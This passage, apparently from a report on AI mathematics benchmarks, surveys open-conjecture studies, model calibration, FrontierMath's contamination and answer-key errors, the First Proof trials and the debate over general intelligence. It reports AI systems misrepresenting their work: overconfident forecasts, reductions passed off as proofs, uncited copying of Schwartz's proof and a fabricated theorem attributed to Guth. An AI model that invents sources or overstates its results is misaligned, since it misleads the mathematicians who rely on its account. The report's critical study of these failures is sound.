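| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

In total, the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Each answer then went to a new instance of the model that had produced it for review, and 84 percent passed. The 105 apparent resolutions that remained covered more than half of the conjectures. A conjecture that went through all three models typically cost about $3.

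Jenne and colleagues warn that these numbers "should not be interpreted as rates of newly solved open problems". No expert verified the answers, and some of the counterexamples probably refute only a conjecture's wording.

Most of the counterexamples were not very original. Jenne and colleagues had a model sort those that passed review into four classes:

- off-the-shelf, meaning an example that a specialist would have on a standard list of things to try
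- a standard construction, made from such examples in a routine way
- a nontrivial modification, which uses known ingredients but requires a choice that isn't obvious
- genuinely novel

About 60 percent of the counterexamples from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro were off-the-shelf, and the rest were standard constructions. Five of the six from GPT-6 Astra Pro were nontrivial modifications. The reviewing model classified none as genuinely novel.

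This reflects the conjectures as well as the models. If an off-the-shelf example refutes a conjecture, the people who posed it may never have spent much time trying to disprove it. The team also found nine proofs of conjectures that were no longer open because a later preprint had already settled them, although three of the nine contained an independent argument.

Jenne and colleagues were most struck by how close to success the failed attempts looked. GPT-6 Astra Pro's unresolved answers contained a median of eight lemmas, theorems or similar statements with proofs. But among the earlier failures, those with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution on the next pass. A mathematician reading such an answer could easily believe one more session would solve the problem.

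### Whether a model knows what it can solve

A mathematician deciding whether to run that extra session might ask the model for its chance of success. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested how far to trust the answer. On August 12, 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half were to be fairly obscure and half moderately well known, and the model had to rate its chance of resolving each one at 50 percent or higher. It gave a probability for every conjecture before the main attempts began, and by September 1 it had tried them all.

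#### Calibration and ranking

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and ranks events well if it gives higher probabilities to those that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can be well calibrated but rank events poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose a model estimates its chances of solving four problems at 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent, then solves only the first. Its ranking is perfect because the problem it solved had the highest estimate, but its calibration is poor because the estimates add up to three expected solutions and it solved one.

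The Brier score measures how far probabilities are from outcomes. It is the average of the squared differences, where a solved problem counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0:

(0.1² + 0.8² + 0.7² + 0.6²) / 4 = 0.375

A score of zero is perfect, and answering "50 percent" every time gives 0.25. To measure ranking, Khaitan and colleagues used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 in the example, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

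#### From 100 conjectures to 87

Khaitan and colleagues first removed eight conjectures that were no longer open when the model gave its probabilities. The model had solved two of them while compiling the list, and other people had already solved the remaining six.

They removed another five because of how the questions were worded. Three had no clear true-or-false answer. The other two left out a condition, and the model's answers, though correct, depended on that omission. One of these conjectures concerned an equation with an exponent a. When a is 0, every function of the relevant kind satisfies the equation, so it was easy to find a function that refuted the conjecture as written.

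That left 87 conjectures, of which the model resolved nine, or 10.3 percent. Without the exclusions, the score would have been 13 out of 100. The team published both numbers, so readers can judge the exclusions.

#### How good the forecasts were

The model's average probability for the 87 conjectures was 61.7 percent, so it expected to resolve about 54 of them. It was overconfident at every level:

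| Stated probability | Conjectures | Resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had answered "50 percent" to everything. It was better at ranking the conjectures by how likely it was to resolve them, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance, but only 5 of the other 70. Someone who could afford only 17 attempts would have done well to choose those 17, even though the model's probabilities were far too high.

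The evidence for good ranking is weaker than it looks. Some of the conjectures are closely related, and a single line of argument resolved three of the nine. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for these links, the plausible range for AUROC was 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value for random guessing. They also did not report how much effort the model spent on each conjecture. If it spent more on those it predicted it would solve, its forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling.

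The overconfidence is much clearer, since nine successes are far fewer than 54. The model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a proof. For example, it estimated a 90 percent chance of success on a conjecture about minimal surfaces, reduced the conjecture to certain inequalities and then could not prove them. Gowers had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Pro.

The nine successes come with Lean proofs, but these assume some geometric facts because Mathlib does not yet cover them. The team also acknowledges that it needs more thorough literature searches to rule out rediscoveries.

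### Why the rates differ

The table puts the main results side by side, using the strictest definition of success that each team applied.

| Study | Problems | What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 Erdős problems | Experts judge the answer correct, relevant and apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 statements from Erdős problems | Lean accepts a proof or disproof | 9 | 2.5% |
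| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 492 OEIS conjectures | Lean accepts a proof or disproof | 44 | 8.9% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | 87 conjectures that the model chose | Lean accepts a proof, which may assume some geometry, and the answer fits the intended question | 9 | 10.3% |
| Jenne and colleagues | 200 random conjectures from recent papers | Another instance of the same model approves the answer | 105 | 52.5% |

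Reported success rates depend heavily on how thoroughly answers are checked. If Feng and colleagues had stopped after the model's review, as Jenne and colleagues did, they would have reported 212 successes out of 700, or 30 percent. Their final figure was about 50 times smaller.

Nobody knows how many of the 105 apparent resolutions in Jenne and colleagues' sample would pass a similar examination. In the Erdős survey, 13 of the 200 graded answers were correct and addressed the intended question. At that rate, about 7 of the 105 would pass. In Khaitan and colleagues' study, 9 of the 11 answers that the model produced after making its forecasts were real solutions. At that rate, about 86 would pass. The first estimate is probably too low, because the models in Jenne and colleagues' study are much better than Aletheia was in December 2025. The second is probably too high, because the 11 answers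 had already passed stricter checks than the 105 had.

Some model reviewers do much better than Aletheia's. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked seven experts for 18 unsolved research problems and ran a system in which separate models write and check the proofs. The system solved five. In one set-up, the reviewer approved 17 of 214 proposed proofs, and the experts agreed with every approval. That is encouraging, but with only 17 approvals, a reviewer whose approvals were wrong 16 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect record. An and colleagues also left out details of many of the failures because people are still working on some of those problems.

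Difficulty also has a large effect on success rates. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran one agent on both of their lists, and its success rate was three and a half times higher on the OEIS conjectures than on the Erdős statements. In the geometric analysis study, the same model resolved 8 of the 46 obscure conjectures that were open when it made its forecasts, but only 1 of the 46 better-known ones.

The studies also span a period in which the models improved quickly. Feng and colleagues got their 0.6 percent with an agent from December 2025, and the results on the OEIS list suggest that a current model would do considerably better on the same 700 problems. Spending per problem also varied, from about $3 for a typical conjecture in Jenne and colleagues' sample to several hundred dollars for some of the Erdős problems.

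Ranking models by these percentages would therefore be meaningless, as would comparing them with the 9 percent of about 4,000 problems on which OpenAI published results in October. A mathematician who wants to know whether a model can help with a particular conjecture should look for the study whose problems are most like that conjecture and check what the study counted as a success.

Even a good list loses value as people and models solve the problems on it. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, nobody had a proof of any of their 68 conjectures in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned one. Later models may have seen the solutions to the five that GPT-6 Astra resolved. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing models only on conjectures that nobody had resolved before the models' training data ended. This keeps the test fair but shortens the list, and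 the remaining problems are likely to be the hardest.

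## Tests whose answers are not public

When a model fails on an open problem, nobody knows whether a solution could have been found. Some organisers therefore set problems that people have already solved, and keep the solutions private. A failure then means that the model didn't find a solution that a person had found, and a success shouldn't come from a memorized solution. But some of these tests have contained misprints or given models generous settings, and one company owned a test used to evaluate its own model.

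### Other routes to a high score

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. If a model has memorized the answers to 40 of a test's 100 questions and can solve 30 percent of the rest, it will score 58 percent, nearly twice what it would score on new questions.

One way to look for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on the original test but only 39 percent on flaws from the previous three months. (The newer flaws may also have been harder, so contamination need not explain the whole drop.)

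Keeping the answers private is better protection, but testing a model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers. Epoch AI ran one of DeepSeek's models on another company's machines to avoid this, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, repeated attempts or checking steps. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

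Most models also have several effort settings, and a company can report the best result. OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra are "the maximum at any effort". If a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each of 41 problems, a single run will average 90 percent, but the best of five independent runs will average about 95 percent. On a test with 1,000 problems, taking the best of five runs would add only about one percentage point.

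### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. By July 2025 the benchmark had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems. Epoch AI published 12 as samples and kept the other 338 off the internet.

A program marks the answers, so every problem needs an answer that a computer can check. The model can run code while it works, then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The answer to one sample problem, in a version with a misprint, was 281,718,171,540, which nobody would guess by luck. But a model can still find an answer without proving anything, by working out small cases and extrapolating from a pattern.

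Epoch AI had reviewers look for such shortcuts, but they couldn't find them all. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, but the problem was easier than it looked.

#### OpenAI's access to the problems

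In early 2025 Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and owned its 300 original problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a separate set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but could have told the contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them.

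The separate set lets outsiders check whether access helps. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on both kinds of problem:

| | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Problems held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

On Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference is statistically significant, and a comparison this small could easily miss a modest advantage. It would also miss an indirect advantage, because if a company used the problems it could see to write similar practice problems, its model would also improve on the problems it hadn't seen.

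The scores of OpenAI's competitors are more reassuring, because only OpenAI has special access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88 percent on the revised Tier 4 in June 2026, so a model can do very well without that access.

#### The announced score of o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored 25 percent on FrontierMath. The released version scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

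Epoch AI suggested three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, and it tested o3 on 180 problems instead of 290. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10 percent on 290 problems is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, o3 would have scored only 16 percent on that set.

Both scores may be accurate, but only the lower one measures the model customers got. The higher one also misled people who knew the test well. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office recalls asking Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, about the announcement. Glazer expected o3 to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the employee later concluded that they had both read too much into the score.

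#### Faulty problems

When Epoch AI first had a sample of the problems re-reviewed, about 1 in 20 needed correction. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and, to be cautious, assumed a rate of 10 percent. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After people checked these, the figure rose to 42 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

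A wrong answer key causes correct answers to be marked wrong. Several models, for example, correctly solved the misprinted sample problem as printed, but the program marked them wrong. Errors like this make models look worse than they are, especially the best models, which would otherwise get credit for more of the affected problems.

The errors also distorted forecasts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported in October 2025 that models had solved 57 percent of the problems at least once. Epoch AI allowed for some faulty problems and judged another 20 percent likely out of reach. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the corrected Tiers 1–3. The models had improved a great deal, but errors in the problems and answer keys had caused part of the earlier limit. The models also helped to find the mistakes in an exam that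 experts had already reviewed, which is some evidence of their ability.

#### From 5 percent to 97.6 percent

The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5 percent to 97.6 percent in 14 months:

| Date | Model | Score | Version of Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
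| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Revised |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Revised |

The jump from 38 to 88 percent is partly due to the revision. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the new version are higher across the board, though the models rank similarly. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so 31 had been sound from the start. In the extreme case, where no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the original version was 62 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent meant it had solved about 61 percent of the sound problems. The rise to 88 percent would then still be large, but about half the size it appears.

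Epoch AI had also loosened the test's limits in November 2025, letting models write ten times as much text per problem because they kept running out of room. Technical failures, however, lowered some scores. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2 percent on Tier 4 in July 2025, but connection errors had affected 8 of its 48 attempts, and Epoch AI generally counted those as wrong.

GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4, a score of 97.6 percent. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described the moment as "end of one era, start of another". A test is saturated when the top scores are so high that it no longer separates strong systems. On Tier 4, even a far better model could solve only one more problem.

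GPT-6 Astra can therefore find the answer to nearly any problem of this kind, including problems that take specialists days. That is a remarkable ability, and skeptics who expected Tier 4 to last for years were wrong. But every Tier 4 problem has a known answer that a program can check, and the model doesn't have to prove anything.

The same model did far worse on open Erdős conjectures. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, a pre-release version resolved 2 of 68 within the budget. Part of the gap comes from having to write a formal proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's unit distance proof is 18 pages long, while a Lean version that also proves the older theorems it relies on is 1.2 million lines. But GPT-5.4 Pro also failed on every problem in Epoch AI's other collection of unsolved problems while it held the record on Tier 4, so a high score on solved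 problems is a poor guide to success on unsolved ones.

### Answers and proofs at the 2025 olympiads

Graders at a mathematical olympiad mark the proof as well as the answer. Problem 1 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how much difference this can make. In the problem, n lines must cover every point in a triangular array with n points on each side. Contestants had to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle.

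For every n from 3 upwards, the possible numbers are 0, 1 and 3. Someone can work this out for n = 3 and correctly guess that it holds for every larger n. That guess would earn full marks on FrontierMath but few of the seven points at the Olympiad, because the hard part is to prove that no other number is possible.

Early reasoning models were much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. In March 2025, researchers gave several of them the problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, within hours of the event. Experts graded the proofs, and no model scored more than 5 percent. One of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, had by one measure scored 20 percent on FrontierMath, which is supposedly much harder.

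Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each company's model solved five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language and scored 35 out of 42 points. Contamination was very unlikely because the problems were new, and a lucky guess would not have earned the points.

OpenAI asked three former Olympiad medallists to mark its proofs, while Google DeepMind sent its proofs to the Olympiad's own coordinators, who marked them by the same criteria as the students' work. Both companies scored 35, the minimum for gold, so losing a single point would have meant silver. With so little margin, there is good reason to prefer graders whom the company didn't choose. OpenAI did publish its proofs, so others could check the marking.

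Official graders can confirm that a proof is correct, but they can't tell from it how many attempts a company made, how much computing power it used or how it chose which proof to submit. They would have to run the model themselves to find that out.

### First Proof's open trial

The organisers of First Proof did not run the models in their first round either. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten problems from their own research, with unpublished proofs of at most five pages. They posted the solutions in encrypted form and made them readable about a week later. People could then confirm that the organisers had not changed the solutions after seeing the AI answers.

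Anyone could enter, and entrants ran their own systems. The organisers did not verify that the systems had worked without human help, and they did not formally grade the entries. Some entries seemed to come from week-long exchanges with mathematicians, although the rules barred mathematical help.

The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed, based on expert feedback, that at least five of its ten proofs were correct. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes an exchange between the internal model and ChatGPT to check and format the proofs. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts. The company called the effort "a fast sprint" and admitted that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

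Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one proof is correct, but they help only a user who can tell which one it is. Anyone else would have to trust a single attempt.

Williams later told Johnson that AI had solved around six to eight of the ten problems, counting all the entries together. Scientific American's *AI Gets a C on Its Hardest Math Test Yet* reports that the companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models. The February round therefore gives some idea of what AI can do with expert help and unreleased models, but not of what one system can do alone.

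### The second batch

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves on machines they controlled (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to submit at most one solution per problem, with no further human input. Only models available to the public on May 28, 2026 could take part, and the teams had to allow publication of their code and logs.

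The mathematicians who supplied problems to First Proof had a proof of at most eight pages for each one. They could discuss the problems with an AI model only if the provider stored none of the data. Before the test, they wrote down how new their argument was and how hard they considered the problem, so the results couldn't influence their opinion. They agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. First Proof accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company owned the problems.

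Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked from a single prompt, without an elaborate harness. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness are harnesses that called the same model many times. Momus, from Princeton, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and technical errors disrupted its run.

The systems produced 39 solutions. Thirty experts graded them, two or three per solution, without knowing which system had written each one. The possible verdicts were "essentially flawless", minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. A proof with an error could receive minor revisions only if the error was so easy to fix that the reviewer would not need to see the fix. The top two verdicts counted as a pass.

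| Problem | Field | Time people needed, or would need, according to the problem's authors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Several days | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | About four years, on and off, for an earlier version | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Not given | ProofCouncil |
| 4 | Metric geometry | About two weeks, part-time | None |
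| 5 | Stochastic differential equations | Four to five weeks | ProofCouncil |
| 6 | Lattice theory | Four to five months | UCLA, ChatGPT |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | A few hours | All four |
| 8 | Matroids and tropical geometry | Not given | None |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Not given | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | None |

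ProofCouncil gave passing answers to six problems, UCLA and ChatGPT to five each, and Princeton to one. ProofCouncil produced no answer to problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it would plausibly have passed that problem too, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem.

The time people needed for a problem was a poor predictor of whether the models could solve it. Problem 6 took two people months, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. No system passed on problem 4, which took its author about two weeks of part-time work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who often have to find out what is true before they can prove it, while the models received finished statements. The pair who worked on problem 6 spent part of those months on a larger conjecture before they realized that they could prove this result.

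The more expensive systems did not always do better than ChatGPT, whose ten answers cost $117 in total. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 for nine problems and gave passing answers to one more problem than ChatGPT. The UCLA harness cost $4,799, about 41 times as much as ChatGPT, and gave passing answers to no more problems than ChatGPT did.

#### Proofs that differed from the known ones

The best answer was ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, which was to decide whether an equation with random noise and an extremely irregular term can have more than one long-run statistical state. ProofCouncil proved that it can't, using a different approach from the human authors, and established a somewhat stronger result on the way. All three reviewers called the proof essentially flawless. ChatGPT also claimed a complete proof, but it overstated a theorem it cited. The proof needed the theorem to hold for every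 starting point, and it holds only for almost every one. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble finding that error.

Problem 3 illustrates why experts had to do the grading. Some items have weights that add up to 1, and each item is included independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which, however the weights are chosen, the total weight of the included items is at least p with probability at least p.

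If p is between 1/2 and 1, two items of weight 1/2 break the rule. The total reaches p only if both items are included, which has probability p², and this is less than p. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, three items of weight 1/3 break it. At least two of them must be included, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, and this is also less than p.

The hard cases are those with p up to 1/3, and nobody knows the full answer. The people who set the problem had proved that the rule holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family appears to be new. The reviewers passed ProofCouncil's proof, but a program that compared it with the official answer would have marked it wrong, because each covers values of p that the other misses.

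The three systems that passed problem 9 gave three different descriptions of the same numbers, and none matched the human description. One was simpler than the human description, but the reviewers found it less natural.

#### Missing and invented sources

Problem 2 is a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands, the one-sided loops made by twisting a strip and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The test used a version with triangles that can stretch, so the models couldn't simply cite that theorem. Schwartz had written in advance that someone who didn't know his solution might work on the problem for years, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

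All three systems that passed had adapted Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places, down to the terminology and the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. UCLA's solution cited two older papers on the subject but not that one. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism. The systems still passed because bad citations could not lower a correct proof's grade below "minor revisions". Keeping the answers private prevents a model from copying the solution itself, but the model can still copy a closely related proof.

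Other solutions cited theorems that don't exist. On problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a result to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The result was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, and the paper contains no such result. Reviewers found missing or incorrect references in at least eight of ChatGPT's ten solutions. They also noticed that solutions from all the systems tended to explain routine steps in great detail but rush through the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments".

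Some systems reported that they had not solved a problem. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4 stated clearly that it did not prove the main result, and the reviewers found real progress in the partial answer. Such an answer is useful to a reader, whereas ChatGPT's invented theorem would mostly have wasted the reader's time.

### The third batch and the limits of ten problems

In October 2026 First Proof changed its scoring to encourage systems to acknowledge when they can't solve a problem. Correctness scores in the third batch ranged from −1 to 1. A wrong proof could lose points, while a blank answer scored 0. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only if the proof is more than 50 percent likely to be correct.

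Five systems took part, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each. An answer counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5:

| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

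Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left five problems blank, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A user who can't check proofs might well prefer a system that leaves a problem blank to one that gives a wrong proof, but a table of correct answers doesn't distinguish between the two.

The harness, the software around the model, could raise or lower the score substantially. ProofCouncil, a harness using GPT-6 Astra, got two more problems right than the model did by itself, but cost $1,888 instead of $36. MerLean used the same model and got three fewer right than the model alone. A score out of ten therefore measures the model and harness together.

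Citations had improved since June but were still weak. First Proof (2026) reports that 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations, compared with 7 for ProofCouncil. It also says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. This comparison puts ProofCouncil's June total at seven, which presumably includes problem 6.

With only ten problems, an improvement of two problems could easily be chance. If a model solves 60 percent of such problems and takes two tests of ten, it will score at least two higher on the second test about a quarter of the time. Even if the ten problems were a random sample, a score of seven would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The problems and the scoring also changed between batches, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the results. The evidence for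 rapid progress is much stronger on FrontierMath, which had far more problems and where scores rose far too much for chance to explain.

The ten problems are not a random sample of research either. For the second batch, the organisers looked for problems that needed an unusual idea but had a short proof. They let GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 try the candidates for up to 30 minutes, and dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published work. This selection makes the test harder than the small questions that come up in everyday research, but it leaves out problems that need a 50-page proof. The organisers also don't yet know of a way to test whether a model can come up with a good conjecture or definition.

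No mathematicians took the test, so the results can't support Nature's statement, made after the second batch, that the models hadn't matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. Each problem came from someone who had already solved it and had often chosen it to suit their own expertise. Few people, if any, could solve six problems in six different fields in a day. A fair comparison would give experts unseen problems from their own fields, with the same time limit.

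First Proof also leaves out the strongest models, because it tests only those that the public can use. Eight days before the deadline for the second batch, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The rule is reasonable, since the organisers wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they can get and to publish everything the systems did. But the results give only a lower bound on what the companies' best models can do.

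Each set of problems can also serve as an unpublished test only once. First Proof published the solutions to the third batch on October 14, and *Continual Graph Memory* later added results for another harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems. Ansatz worked offline, and a language model compared its results with the published answers without reviewing the proofs. These results are much weaker evidence than the original test, even if Ansatz never saw the solutions. The organisers have to find new problems and new reviewers for each batch, and they plan to run the fourth in January 2027.

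## What success in mathematics shows about general reasoning

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. It says that if removing any one link never breaks a network apart, you can choose loops in the network that together use every link exactly twice. In July 2026 the same model scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games on which 100 percent means playing at least as efficiently as an ordinary person. The low scores "puzzled" the company, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

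The conjecture can be taken as evidence of general reasoning and the games as evidence against it, so any conclusion has to explain both.

### The case that human-level intelligence has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues from philosophy, linguistics and data science argued that leading language models already have general intelligence. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require breadth across many fields and depth within them, but not perfection, since no person is perfect. In a university article by Erika Johnson, Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

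They describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second, expert level requires gold-medal Olympiad results and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They put the leading models of February at the expert level.

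Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument for judging machines by what they do. On this view, we infer that other people understand something from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, so we should do the same with machines. A pocket calculator still fails by this standard because it does only one thing.

The mathematical results since February strengthen this case. An open problem has no published answer to memorize. OpenAI's October release also covered most broad areas of mathematics with one model, usually from a single prompt, which a system with one clever trick could not have done. Leech and colleagues recall that only five years earlier, every AI system struggled with simple primary-school word problems. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the organisers of the ARC puzzles think the Navier–Stokes and Riemann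 proofs drew on the same abilities as their ARC-AGI-3 games: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments at Daily Nous that behaviour can't define intelligence. In principle, a gigantic table of questions and answers could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table can no longer explain what real models do, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to put in it. But Maudlin also argued, more modestly, that it matters how a system produces its answers. When a person proves a theorem, we know they have a human brain, and we know what else human brains can do. We can't assume that a model that proves a theorem can do those other things too.

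*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, a theory of mind in which a machine is judged by how it behaves. People who reject functionalism can accept every proof and still deny that the models think. Test scores will not settle that disagreement, but they can show whether a model that proves theorems also reasons well about other things.

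### Why mathematics may be a special case

Mathematics suits the way developers train reasoning models. A developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, has it write many solutions, and uses a program to check which ones reach that answer. Training then makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. The developer can repeat this millions of times without anyone reading the solutions. No program can check a legal strategy or a plan for treating a patient as easily.

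Checking also helps after training. If a model produces one valid proof in 20 attempts, Lean can identify it, whereas a customer who gets one good piece of business advice in 20 attempts has to work out which one it is.

If models succeed in mathematics because results are easy to check, they should also do well at programming and games, where checking is easy, and less well where it's hard or slow. The proofs would then be real achievements but a poor guide to a model's judgment in areas that are harder to check.

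Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply to Chen and colleagues that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that developers train for them. They also argue that the Nature piece succeeds only by weakening the definition of general intelligence, which originally required flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions. People in this debate do use several definitions, and mathematics contributes something different to each:

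| Who uses it | General intelligence is the ability to | What a solved open problem contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | Strong evidence about one group of tasks |
| Legg and Hutter (2007), whom Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite | Achieve goals across a broad range of environments | Evidence about one unusually orderly environment |
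| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Very little, because the model has already trained on a vast amount of mathematics |
| OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Little, because few people are paid to prove theorems |

OpenAI's mathematical results are therefore less relevant under its definition than its announcements might suggest. The company published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, a test built from paid work, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

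Some skeptical arguments have also become outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that solved Erdős problems "do not alter this assessment" because the models mainly searched and recombined existing techniques. By May that description no longer fit the best results. They also wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with a correct 199-page proof. Their complaint that models depend on people to choose tasks has held up better, since people chose the problems in nearly all the famous cases.

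### Altered problems

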